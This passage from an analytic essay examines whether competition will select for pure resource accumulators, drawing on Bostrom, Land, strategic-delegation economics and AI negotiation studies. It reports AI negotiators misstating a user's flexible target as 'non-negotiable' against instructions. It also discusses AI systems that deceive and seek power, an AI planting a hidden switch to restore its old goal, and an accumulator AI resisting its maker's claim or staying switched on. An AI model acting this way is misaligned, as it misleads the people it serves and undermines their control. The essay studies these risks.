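Assadi also explains why recent history may make selection look weaker than it is. Many people now live far above subsistence and have resources to spare for things that give them no competitive advantage. Technology has also been changing too quickly for any practice to stay advantageous long enough to take over. By the formula, a 1% advantage multiplies the odds in the faster type's favour by only 2.7 over 100 periods, so if a new invention changes which practices are advantageous every 100 periods, a tiny minority stays small. If technology stops advancing, the same advantage could keep compounding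 indefinitely.

### Giving in early

Bostrom thinks the effects of selection could also appear long before selection has had time to work. A power that expects to lose if it keeps spending on good lives may cut back before any rival has overrun it. It would then be making, for good reasons, the same change that selection would have produced.

Whether settlers should cut back on spending depends on what they gain by it. Suppose a settler holds 100 units and expects to lose everything in five years if it doesn't change course. It could spend all 100 on good lives before then, or it could put everything into expansion and might survive the contest with 200 units. Cutting back is better only if the settler's chance of surviving that way is more than 50%. A settler that is certain to lose no matter what it does should spend everything at once, which is the opposite of what an accumulator would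 do.

Cutting back also changes an agent's conduct without changing its goal. Bostrom's powers abandon their eudaemonic activities, but nothing in the reasoning requires them to stop wanting those activities. Expecting defeat therefore gives an agent no reason to make accumulation its goal, unless rivals respond to goals they can see. The danger is that the cuts last, because each power cuts back in response to the others and none can resume the abandoned activities without falling behind. Over a long enough period, successors may inherit the old goal in name only, and may lose it without anyone having decided to give it up.

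### Means that turn into ends

In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Carlsmith described a steady pressure toward pure accumulation. An agent that begins to value growth or power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that values them only as means. If so, selection will favour it, and then favour others that go slightly further, so no agent has to become a Locust in one step. When an audience member pointed out that the first Locusts would probably be only half-Locusts, Carlsmith replied that the same pressure would still exist.

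Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. If types of agent can beat each other in a circle, selection might keep changing the population without ever settling on pure accumulators. The argument that selection favours agents that value resources for their own sake also requires that valuing them this way gives a real advantage. An agent that wants land for its own sake doesn't have to work out why it wants land, but if a patient settler who wants land as a means makes the same decisions, the reasoning avoided may be too little to matter.

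Nick Land, a British philosopher known for the view that people should speed up capitalism and technology, believes the process is much further along. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that one question had guided twenty years of work: whether capitalism and AI are heading for the same end. The essay *Teleoplexy* describes how capital builds up when people divert resources from immediate consumption into improving the equipment they produce with. In the interview *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê explains that competition makes producers put most of their profits into better means of production, which bring more profits to reinvest, so that improving the means of production in effect becomes the purpose of the whole system.

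Land applies the same idea to minds. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes a passage in which he claims that Omohundro's basic drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are the only real purposes, and that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Land thinks a machine that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will beat any machine that works for something else. The winner would want greater capability more than territory, but it would need a great deal of territory to become more capable.

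Pollack thinks the claim about nature may well be true. Our moral feelings could have begun as adaptations that helped our ancestors' genes spread. But Pollack replies that if there are no purposes beyond nature, people are free to choose whatever goals they like, including a healthy and happy society. Knowing where a goal came from doesn't give anyone a reason to drop it.

The claim about nature is also weaker evidence for Land's prediction than it looks. Evolution made people want several means of reproducing for their own sake, such as sex and raising children, but it did not make them want to reproduce as much as possible. As Bostrom points out, a man who wanted that would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. People use contraception and have far fewer children than they could support. So a means that becomes an end can stop serving the purpose that produced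 it, and there is no obvious reason why the new end should be acquisition rather than music. Bostrom expects that selection would catch up if technology and society stopped changing for long enough. Even then, people might not evolve a direct desire for descendants, since an instinctive dislike of birth control would have the same effect.

One of Land's defenders online argues that a machine that wants paperclips has to keep translating that goal into new terms as its understanding of physics changes, while a machine seeking only power can avoid this work. This objection is better than the one about storage space, because an agent does have to know what its goal means before it can act on it. But the settler can put off the translation during the race and do it once it has land to use, much as Shulman's probes wait for further orders.

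Jessica Taylor takes a position between Land and those who think any goal can go with any level of intelligence. *The Obliqueness Thesis* argues that some parts of a mind are neither beliefs on which all intelligent minds would agree nor values that intelligence leaves unchanged. If this is right, an agent that keeps learning can't be sure that its goal will stay the same, but this doesn't support the idea that all goals converge.

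In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the Darwinian argument to AI systems themselves. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that take over human work, deceive people and gain power. People decide which systems to build and copy, so this is more like breeding than like evolution in the wild, and a breeder can choose obedient animals as well as fast ones. The argument is therefore strongest where competition keeps people from being selective. Robin Hanson has since written about the same pressures and welcomes them. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson argues that weak selection has let human culture drift for several centuries, and takes some hope from capitalists now making, owning and shaping AI.

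### Copying without mistakes

Selection requires variation. In living things, variation arises by accident when cells miscopy genes, but digital agents could avoid nearly all such accidents. Bostrom suggests comparing each copy of an upload with the original several times before running it. If three independent checks each missed one faulty copy in a million, all three would miss only one in a million trillion. Designers could also encrypt a machine's control system so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine rather than change what it does.

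Assadi adds that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system needn't age or die, and if its goals did drift, somebody could restore an earlier version. A civilisation that let such systems make its important decisions and enforce its laws might keep its values from changing at all. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have also argued that institutions run by advanced AI could hold to fixed goals for very long periods. One online essayist put the chance that competition will go on shaping values at more than 30%, although many people expect someone to fix them for good soon.

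Bostrom accepts the point about copying errors but doubts it is enough. Agents also change when they grow, learn, acquire new abilities or encounter new ideas, and uploads that share mental modules may combine them in ways nobody predicted. Any of these changes could turn a eudaemonic agent into a maximiser. Preventing this completely might require a society that bans experimentation and never reorganises, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

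Even rare changes add up if they all go one way. Suppose one eudaemonic agent in a thousand turns into a maximiser each generation and none turns back. After 1,000 generations, only about 37% of the original type remain, even if maximisers grow no faster than anyone else. Bostrom notes that changes in the opposite direction would have to balance these losses. Such changes might not happen, because an agent that has begun to value acquisition for its own sake has the usual reasons to protect that goal.

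Bostrom proposes a safety pact as a possible remedy. Before an agent changes itself, it gives others it trusts the power to reverse the change if they judge that its earlier self would not have approved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to do this. The pact deals with a weakness in Assadi's suggestion, since a system whose goals have drifted won't want anyone to restore the old version. But if the overseer never learns, it may not understand the changes it has to judge, and if it learns along with the agent, its values may drift too.

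So error correction is an answer to the claim that mutation will inevitably produce pure accumulators. It applies much less to agents that change because they have understood something new, and those agents are the most likely to be good at gathering resources. It also doesn't help if the population already contains maximisers, since they can copy themselves just as faithfully.

### Stopping the contest

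The other way to stop selection is to change what succeeds. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and using the money to support eudaemonic minds. Uploads would then outsource only the work they gained most from outsourcing, and the hobbyists would no longer fall behind. An ordinary market wouldn't provide this support by itself, because even if a million people wanted eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, each would leave it to the others to pay for them.

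A single country or planet couldn't control selection on its own. If it taxed its most productive members, it would grow more slowly than its neighbours, and selection would resume between it and them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process, because it has no outside rivals to fall behind. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government, a lasting alliance or even a moral code that everyone helps to enforce.

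To keep control over distant colonies, a singleton could send out only settlers that want to obey its basic laws and to make sure that their descendants do too. It could also delay colonising space until it knew how to build such settlers. This plan relies on the kind of reliable goal-copying that Bostrom doubts elsewhere, but only this one desire has to be copied, and the settlers can change in many other ways.

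Eudaemonic agents might survive even without a singleton at the start. Bostrom imagines a war in which agents can verifiably and permanently commit themselves to one side, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. Rival coalitions would then compete for allies, and eudaemonic agents that joined the winners early could obtain a permanent guarantee of safety in return. The result would be the same as with a singleton, but reaching it would be much more dangerous.

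Assadi counts three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or defences so good that each power can ignore its rivals. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, the chance that humanity fails to choose its future is at least the chance that all three are missing. With invented figures of 50% for no world government, 60% for no strong coordination if there is no world government, and 50% for weak defences if there is neither, the chance that all three are missing is 15%. One has to be very confident of at least one safeguard to bring it close to zero. Much of that 15% might contain no pure accumulators, since farming was also an evolutionary outcome and did not turn people into pure accumulators.

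Even agents with good defences would leave unclaimed territory to faster rivals. A singleton could stop that race within its borders, but the problem may return beyond them. Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that it arises again whenever two civilisations from different planets meet.

Preventing this selection could do more harm than allowing it. Bostrom warns that a singleton might become an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove. Carlsmith is frightened by the idea of an authority that decides which kinds of agent may exist, but still thinks the best futures probably require some restraint on Locust-like values.

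Land's online defender argues that even a singleton can't relax, because it has to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee. It does have to do these things, but only well enough to stay in power. With no rival to overtake it, a singleton that spends a tenth of its resources on good lives loses only that tenth.

### Who would build the first one?

If every agent in a population were like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, protecting its goal and copying itself without error, selection would have no pure accumulators to favour. Some agent would have to make the first one, and the argument that conversion scores zero applies to that agent.

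*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) gives the common answer that if you don't do it, someone else will. Sotala compares people who shed their human traits to Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that evolved in a laboratory by losing everything it didn't need to copy itself, and outgrew the original. But "someone else will" is a poor reason for the settler to convert, since the settler values land won by its converted self no more than land won by a rival.

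Selection is a better reason than rational choice to expect that someone will make a pure accumulator. The first maker doesn't have to be rational or care about good lives. Some people might build an accumulator because they admire growth or intelligence for its own sake, as Land's followers do. Others might do it by mistake, because they optimise imperfectly or fail to foresee how a change will affect them. If ten million agents each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of making one, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 22,000.

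A new accumulator would still need time to grow. If it started with a billionth of all resources and a 1% advantage, it would hold less than a thousandth after 1,300 periods, so its neighbours would have plenty of time to notice it and act together. If its holdings relative to everyone else's doubled every three days, it would pass a thousandth in two months. The case for selection is therefore much stronger for software that copies itself quickly than for settlers who spread slowly.

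A perfectly rational agent might also deliberately build a pure accumulator of resources as a tool, if it expected that to get it more of what it wants than its own efforts would.

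## When it pays to appoint an agent greedier than oneself

An agent with different goals is worth appointing only if it would serve the settler's goals better than an agent that shares them. Economists have studied this problem in firms since the 1980s. An owner who wants profit must choose between a manager who also wants profit and one who cares about sales as well.

In 1985, the economist John Vickers showed that an owner can earn more by hiring a manager who values sales as well as profit than by hiring one who values only profit. Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987) and Sklivas (*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, 1987) then worked out which contracts rival owners would choose if they all reasoned this way. Economists call this use of managers strategic delegation.

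### Paying a manager for sales

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. The owners publish their managers' contracts, and then the managers choose how much to produce. Each contract rewards the manager in proportion to

w × profit + (1 − w) × revenue.

Since profit is revenue minus cost, this equals revenue minus w × cost, so the manager acts as if each unit cost only 40w. A manager with w = 1 wants what the owner wants, and one with w = 0 cares only about sales. If the two managers act as if their unit costs were c₁ and c₂, the first firm produces (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3, which gives the following results.

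| First firm's w | Second firm's w | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |
| 0 | 1 | 46.7 and 6.7 | 46.7 | 311 and 44 |
| 0 | 0 | 33.3 and 33.3 | 33.3 | −222 and −222 |

If only one owner uses such a contract, her best choice is w = 0.625. Her manager then makes 30 units, the rival's manager cuts back to 15 to limit the fall in price, and her profit rises from 400 to 450. She couldn't get this by announcing that she would produce 30 units herself, because the rival would have no reason to believe her. If the rival did believe her and made only 15, her most profitable output would be 22.5. A manager with w = 0.625 would still want to make 30.

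The other owner can do the same, and once both have chosen w = 0.7, neither gains by changing her contract. Each then earns 288, less than if both had hired ordinary managers. But an owner who switched back to an ordinary manager while her rival kept an aggressive one would earn only 256.

A manager who cares only about sales is too aggressive for either owner. Against an ordinary rival, he wins seven-eighths of the market, but his owner earns 311, less than the 400 she would have earned with an ordinary manager. If both owners hire such managers, both firms sell every unit at a loss. In this market, then, an owner has reason to hire a manager who gives some weight to sales, but hiring a pure accumulator, who cares about nothing else, would cost her money.

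The more it costs to expand, the more the best agent cares about that cost. If each unit cost 20 instead of 40, a lone owner's best choice would be w = 0, and she would earn 800, compared with 711 if her agent shared her aims. A settler early in a race, when new territory takes little to acquire and yields a great deal, might likewise do best with an agent that wants only to expand.

A manager who cares only about sales resembles the expansionist in the race for galaxies, because the expansionist doesn't care how many resources it burns on the way. A hoarder would run the firm for profit. So an owner in the duopoly has a reason to hire someone who is partly an expansionist, but no reason to prefer a hoarder to an agent that shares her goals, since those two would make the same decisions during the contest.

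It's unclear how often real owners reason like this. Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, tested a model of this kind against data on executives' pay and failed to confirm its predictions. The effects of profits and sales on pay varied a lot between firms and industries. This is weak evidence against the theory as advice, since owners may miss the opportunity or find that rivals don't believe their contracts. Fershtman and Judd also find that owners stay closer to rewarding profit alone when they are uncertain about costs. That makes sense, because a manager who underweights costs does the most damage when costs turn out to be high.

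### When a rival hits back

The aggressive manager makes money for the owner only because the rival backs off. Backing off is the rival's best response when firms choose quantities, but firms that compete on price tend to answer a price cut with one of their own. Fershtman and Judd find that under price competition, owners give managers less than the firm's full marginal profit for each extra sale, so managers compete less aggressively than the owners would. Sklivas concludes that delegation moves quantity competition towards the perfectly competitive outcome and price competition towards the collusive one.

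For example, suppose two firms make slightly different products, and each sells 240 − 3 × its own price + 2 × its rival's price. Units still cost 40. Ordinary managers both charge 90, and each firm earns 7,500. If the owners can choose contracts, they settle on w = 4/3, which penalises their managers for sales. The managers then charge 100, and each firm earns 8,400. Here both owners gain by hiring agents who are less greedy than they are.

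A losing settler therefore needs to know how its neighbour will react. A greedier agent helps the settler if the neighbour gives up land when it meets an aggressive agent, but a gentler one may leave the settler with more if the neighbour speeds up or arms itself. Either reaction is possible in a race for empty territory. A neighbour that is nearly level has a strong reason to speed up when it sees a rival do so, while one that has fallen far behind might give up the race and spend what it has.

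*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division in pricing software. It studies two firms that let learning algorithms set their prices, where the owners choose only how fast the algorithms learn. Both algorithms are certain to end up at the low, competitive price, so the owners care about the profits they make before then. A firm whose algorithm learns faster undercuts its rival sooner. In some markets this slows the rival's own price cuts, and each owner wants the fastest algorithm available. In others it speeds up the rival's cuts, and the owner may do better with a slower algorithm. In one example, where the rival's learning speed is 1, the best speed for the other firm is about 0.91.

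Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that if faster learning is an advantage and nothing limits its speed, the owners' choices never settle, because each would always gain by choosing a slightly higher speed. This is the closest result in this literature to a race towards unlimited greed. But it depends on faster learning having no drawback, whereas the owners in the duopoly stop at w = 0.7 because overproduction reduces their profits.

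### Who has to see the contract

Hiring a greedy manager lowers the owner's profit if the rival doesn't know he is greedy. Suppose the owner hires him with w = 0.625 but keeps the contract secret. The rival assumes that he is an ordinary manager, so it produces 20. The greedy manager produces 27.5, the price falls to 52.5, and the owner earns 344 instead of the 400 she would have earned with an ordinary manager.

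The contract also has to be binding. Once the rival has committed to making 15 units, the owner would like to secretly switch her manager to w = 1. He would then make 22.5 units and earn her 506. A rival that expects this will ignore the published contract. Miller and colleagues' argument about visible goals has the same problem.

If the firms compete repeatedly, the rival may learn to produce less without ever seeing the manager's contract. It sees him produce 27.5 units and cuts its own output to 16.25, its best response. The manager then raises his output to a little over 29, the rival cuts again, and they end up close to 30 and 15. But against a rival that reacts only to past output, the owner could get the same result by producing 30 units every time herself. If she has the patience to keep doing this, she doesn't need a greedy manager, just as the patient Eudaimonians don't need to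 become Locusts.

Even when the owner does delegate, she might not need an agent with different goals. The manager with w = 0.7 acts as if units cost 28, so a loyal profit-maximiser would behave identically if she told him that they cost 28. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study this kind of deception by people who use learning programs to bid or trade for them. They treat the users' choice of what to tell their programs as a game in its own right, and find that users generally have an incentive to misreport.

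*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube 2026) states that the most a user can gain by misdescribing themselves to their agent is the difference between the result of the best action that any report could make the agent take and the result of the action it takes on an honest report. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at 80, the winner pays its own bid, and the highest competing bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An agent that bids the reported value will bid 80 and gain nothing even when it wins. If the advertiser reports 40, the agent wins 40% of the time and gains 40 with each win, or 16 per auction on average. If the agent already chose the best bid for its user, the user would gain nothing by lying.

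That result doesn't rule out a benefit from appointing a greedier agent, even when a loyal one is available, because Dube measures the gain with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. In the duopoly, if the rival's output is fixed at 20 units, a loyal manager also makes 20, and no false report improves on that. A greedier manager raises the owner's profit only if the rival changes its output in response.

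### Beating the rival instead of getting rich

So far the owner has wanted to maximise her profit. Suppose instead that only the more profitable firm will survive, so she wants the largest possible lead over her rival. Her best choice is w = 0.25, whatever contract the rival has. Against an ordinary manager, this gives her a profit of 400 and her rival 100. That is 50 less for her and 125 less for her rival than under the contract that maximises her own profit.

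The economist Milton Friedman argued that competition would leave only firms that behave as if they maximise profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that this isn't generally true when firms have market power. A firm that forgoes profit can lower its own chance of survival and still outlast its competitors if it lowers theirs by more. Schaffer calls such behaviour spiteful, although the manager in the duopoly needn't feel any spite. He produces more than is good for his firm because he likes sales, and this hurts the rival as a side effect.

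If both owners choose w = 0.25, each firm makes 30 units, the price falls to 40, and neither makes any profit. A settler in this position would hold half of the territory but have nothing to spend on good lives. Both owners would be better off if both wanted only profit, since each would then earn 288, but neither can improve her relative position by backing down.

Even this test doesn't favour the sales-only manager at these costs. Against an ordinary rival he gains a lead of 267, compared with 300 for the manager with w = 0.25. When the two meet, the sales-only manager loses 122 and the other loses 89. But if units cost a third of the highest possible price or less, the relative test favours a manager who cares only about sales, or one more extreme still. Competition between a few powerful rivals could therefore produce something very like a Locust if only the leader survives and expansion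 takes few resources.

### Which preferences survive

Evolution can produce the same result as the owners' calculation without anyone choosing a contract, if agents are born with different preferences and those that get higher payoffs become more common. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that in almost every game of a broad class, an agent whose preferences opponents can observe does better with some distortion of those preferences than with none. They point out that the same is true of hiring a delegate, so the gain from delegation is not limited to the duopoly example.

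A very small distortion illustrates their reasoning. Suppose the owner lowers w from 1 to 0.99. If the rival doesn't react, her profit falls only from 400 to 399.96, because a slight departure from the best output costs almost nothing. If the rival sees the contract and cuts back, her profit rises to about 402.6. Some small distortion pays because its effect on the opponent usually outweighs its negligible direct cost.

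The proof doesn't specify which distortion helps. If a little altruism helps in a particular game, a little spite will hurt, and in another game the reverse may be true. The proof requires that agents can adjust their actions by small amounts and that their best actions aren't at the limit of what they can do. A settler already expanding as fast as physics allows wouldn't change its speed if it became slightly fonder of land, so its neighbours would have nothing new to react to.

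This counts against the claim that selection leads to pure accumulators. In these models, payoff is whatever makes a type spread, which for settlers means resources. An agent with undistorted preferences wants only payoff, so a settler with such preferences is a pure accumulator. Heifetz and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect that a population whose members can see each other's goals will not end up as pure accumulators. The survivors will also want something else, though that might be as unattractive as a love of expansion or revenge.

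One of their examples can be matched to the duopoly. Each agent's true payoff is (α − b × its opponent's action − its own action) × its own action, and agents may overestimate the return to their own actions. The population settles on an overestimate of

b²α/(4 + 2b − b²).

In the duopoly, α is 100 − 40 = 60, and b approaches 1 because the firms' products are the same. The formula then gives 12, so an agent acts as if each unit costs 40 − 12 = 28, as the manager with w = 0.7 does. Selection therefore leads to the same w that the profit-seeking owners chose, well above 0.25. The model has two large populations, and each type competes for its place with others in its own population, not with the opponent it meets, so hurting that opponent doesn't help it survive. A settler with one neighbour has more reason to fear spiteful rivals than a settler with thousands of scattered neighbours.

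In the same example, distortions survive even when agents observe each other's preferences with noise, as long as the noise is bounded so that they can still tell some distorted types from undistorted ones. Heifetz and colleagues report similar results when preferences are hidden in a fraction of encounters, or when agents send costly signals about them.

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that a stable outcome must be efficient when agents can observe each other's preferences. If this held for the two firms, each would make 15 units and earn 450. The reasoning is that in a population with an inefficient outcome, newcomers could cooperate when they recognised each other and otherwise behave like everyone else. They would do at least as well as the others and would spread. Heifetz and colleagues allow preferences to vary only along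 a given scale, such as from spite to altruism, which may leave no room for newcomers that cooperate selectively.

When nobody can see preferences, Dekel and colleagues find that stable outcomes must be Nash equilibria, in which each agent's action is the best reply to the others' as measured by true payoff. In the duopoly, both firms would go back to making 20 units. Pure hoarders could then survive, but so could any agent that behaves as they do, including a settler that gathers land to support good lives. Selection would not favor one over another until one of them started spending.

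Between these extremes, it matters how agents observe each other's goals. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, discusses the earlier paper's result that an equilibrium that is stable when goals are hidden may stop being stable if agents can sometimes see an opponent's goals perfectly, however rarely. Pardo shows that if agents instead receive an almost uninformative signal of those goals, every strict equilibrium stays stable no matter how often they receive it. A settler therefore has more reason to choose its agent's goals for their effect on rivals if rivals sometimes read the agent's code than if they only ever get vague hints.

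### Delegating to AI agents

People now face a version of the owners' choice when they decide how an AI agent should bargain for them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes one way to set an agent's w, which is to fine-tune a language model towards chosen preferences. One of its tests has two agents set prices in a repeated duopoly. Most users, however, don't fine-tune their agents and only write instructions for them.

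Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on the same small OpenAI model. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations. When they reached a deal, dominant agents claimed more of the value and warm agents claimed less, but warm agents reached deals more often. As a result, warm agents earned more overall in negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. An owner who judged agents only by the deals they closed would pick one that was too aggressive.

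These results are more about an agent's manner than its goals, since a friendly agent can still want everything. But they fit the division between rivals that retreat and rivals that don't. In a negotiation, the other side can walk away, and then the agent's toughness gains its owner nothing.

AI agents may be unusually good at the commitment that delegation requires. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), they can stay dominant despite emotional appeals and can start each negotiation unaffected by the last one, which people find difficult. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people handed their decisions to autonomous agents and couldn't change course during the game. Cooperation rose, apparently because the agents didn't react emotionally to others' actions. The same review warns that delegation can also lead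 to more selfish behaviour and even cheating, so the ability to commit doesn't determine what people will commit to.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) suggests that people who realise they are facing a language model that readily makes concessions may rationally become more aggressive. This would give the model's owner a reason to appoint a tougher one. The paper also suggests that repeated dealings with highly extractive agents could weaken people's norms of fairness. If so, tougher agents would gradually lose the accommodating opponents that made them profitable.

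Some agents are already greedier than their principals, though nobody chose to make them so. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compares AI negotiators with and without a user present. When a user was present, the agents made smaller concessions in six of seven games and were more likely to present flexible preferences as fixed limits. One user described a figure as a strong target rather than a minimum and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Presenting preferences as fixed limits barely correlated with results (the median correlation was 0.08). In the duopoly, the rival retreats because it knows that the manager intends to flood the market. But a negotiator has little reason to believe that an agent's target is non-negotiable when every agent says the same.

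## Whether an accumulating successor can be made to give the resources back

A factory owner who hires a greedy manager still collects the profits, because a court would stop the manager from taking the factory. A settler that hands its territory to a pure accumulator may have no court to appeal to. The accumulator's only final goal is land, so it has as much reason to resist its maker's claim as a stranger's.

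### How much has to come back

In the opening example, an accumulating successor survived the contest 90% of the time. If it then returns r of every 100 units, handing over to it scores 0.9 × r. The settler gains only if this is higher than the score of its best alternative, so the break-even return is the alternative's score divided by the successor's chance of survival. The last column shows the break-even return if that chance falls to 60%.

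| The settler's best alternative | Score | Break-even return if the successor survives 90% of the time | Break-even return if it survives 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal and spend along the way | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| Convert partly | 12 | 13 | 20 |
| Imitate an accumulator badly | 40 | 44 | 67 |
| Imitate an accumulator well | 85 | 94 | More than 100 |

A settler that is about to be overrun could accept a successor that kept almost nine-tenths of everything, but a settler that imitates well should refuse nearly every such arrangement. If the settler cares only about the expected number of good lives, a 50% chance of getting all the land back is as good as getting half of it for certain. A safeguard is therefore worth having if it raises the expected share of land returned by a larger factor than it lowers the successor's chance of survival.

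### Goals that come to an end

The settler could build a successor that wants land until the contest is over and wants good lives afterwards. Shulman's probes, which turn to welfare once they can go no further, are successors of this kind. But a successor whose final goal includes good lives at all is not a pure accumulator. It is another imitator, and rivals that can read goals will see that it wants good lives later.

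A goal that expires is harder to classify. Suppose the successor wants to hold as much land as possible on a certain date and cares about nothing after that. It would have no reason to resist when the settler came to collect, but it would also have no reason to leave the land usable or to avoid debts due the next morning. Neighbours that knew the date could wait for it.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) doubts that an accumulator would stop on time even if its maker designed it to. Gans uses an economic model of a "jungle", in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power, and can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in accumulating it. Gans proves that the paperclip AI will leave the second AI off, because the second AI would use all the resources to become more powerful,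 and the paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips instead of a few. Requiring the second AI to hand over whatever it isn't using wouldn't help, because the second AI would be using everything.

The paperclip maker might instead give the second AI the goal of fetching resources for it. The second AI would then have to decide when its job was done. As long as it sees some chance that its maker will need it again or need more power, it has a reason to stay switched on and keep accumulating, which leaves its maker with fewer resources.

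This argument shows that the second AI would probably keep something, but not how much. If it held back 5 of every 100 units in case of further trouble, it would still barely meet the highest threshold in the table. Gans's paperclip maker can also safely go on making a few paperclips by itself, but a settler that is certain to lose everything scores zero whatever it does, so even a tiny chance of getting land back would justify switching the accumulator on. Gans grants that the proof fails if an AI can become powerful itself while keeping its original goal, which is what the imitator hopes to do.

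### Hiding a way back

If rivals can read goals, the settler may want a successor that really is a pure accumulator during the contest and stops being one afterwards. Miller and colleagues describe how an AI might attempt this. Before changing its utility function, the AI hides something like a computer virus near its code to restore the old function after a set time. The change back has to be involuntary, because by then the AI will want to keep its new goal.

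The new self can work this out too. In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, the former paperclip maximiser doesn't remember planting such a switch, but it realises that its past self may have given it false memories. It therefore uses considerable computing power to search for one. It even considers destroying itself so that it can never turn back, but decides that the danger is too small to justify this. Rivals also have reason to worry, since they agreed to treat the AI better only because its goal had changed. Miller and colleagues point out that both the search and the rivals' suspicion make the original change less worthwhile.

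The settler needs a hidden switch most when rivals can see through an imitator, but those rivals are also the most likely to find the switch. The switch must also survive every redesign, and a successor that rewrites its code from scratch might delete it without knowing it was there. If the switch has an even chance of working and suspicion cuts the successor's chance of survival to 60%, the plan scores 30. That is three times what the settler gets by spending as it goes, but little more than a third of what a good imitator gets.

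### Owning the accumulator

The settler could instead stay in charge, own the land, and employ the accumulator as a subagent. This works only as long as someone can enforce the ownership. Bostrom suggests that more productive rivals might take eudaemonic agents' property by staging a coup, carrying out a series of small raids, or influencing governments to pass laws that unfairly favour them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. An accumulator employed by the settler could take the land more easily than an outside rival could, since it would already hold it.

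Collecting a share of the land regularly, instead of waiting until the end, helps only a little. Suppose the settler starts ten times as strong as its accumulator, and its own strength stays fixed while the accumulator grows by 5% a period. If the settler collects nothing, the accumulator matches its strength after about 47 periods. If the settler takes a fifth of the growth and spends it on good lives, this takes about 59 periods. The delay is short, and collecting gives outside rivals the same 1% advantage that ruined the settler who spent as it went. Taking all the growth would keep the accumulator weak, but then it would be no use in the contest.

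A stronger third party could enforce the settler's claim. But a power that can make an accumulator give up its land can probably also protect the settler from the Locusts, and then the settler has less need of an accumulator. Firms are in an unusual position because the law protects the owner's factory but lets her competitors undercut her. Delegating to a greedy agent makes the most sense where, as here, ownership is secure but competition is fierce.

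The settler can also delegate work that doesn't give anyone else control of the land. Gans expects the paperclip maker to switch on AIs that only do research, because it can withhold resources from them. The settler might have a specialist design faster probes, then launch them itself. This is safe if the specialist can't use its inventions to seize power, as Gans assumes of the research AIs in his model.

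### Would a successor share the goal?

The settler could easily get the land back from a successor that was better at gathering it and also wanted good lives. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that such successors are so hard to make that many AI systems able to improve themselves would choose not to. Salib says an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a smarter-than-human AI threatens people. The more common view, taken in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, is that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal.

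Even a successor with exactly the same goal may not give the resources back. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible itself, and builds a more capable AI with the same goal. The new AI wants to make the paperclips itself, so the two compete for metal and the original loses. Salib thinks such self-regarding goals are the likely default, because training usually rewards a system for what it does rather than for what happens in the world at large.

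The two AIs could instead share a single objective function, the measure used to reward behaviour during training. But a trained system may not value what the function measures. An AI that was rewarded for making paperclips by bending wire may have come to value bending. If it trains a successor on the same function, the successor may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that. The original would then regard the successor as a disaster, even though it makes more paperclips.

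Salib also describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys at least as much as the chests they opened. A settler that trained its successor to gather land for good lives might similarly get an accumulator without meaning to build one.

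Readers of an online version of the argument objected that many improvements don't change an agent's goals. An AI could buy faster chips, gather better information, or run short-lived copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but thinks even this could change an AI's priorities. A human mind running at enormous speed, for example, would face different opportunity costs and find it hard to deal with such a slow world.

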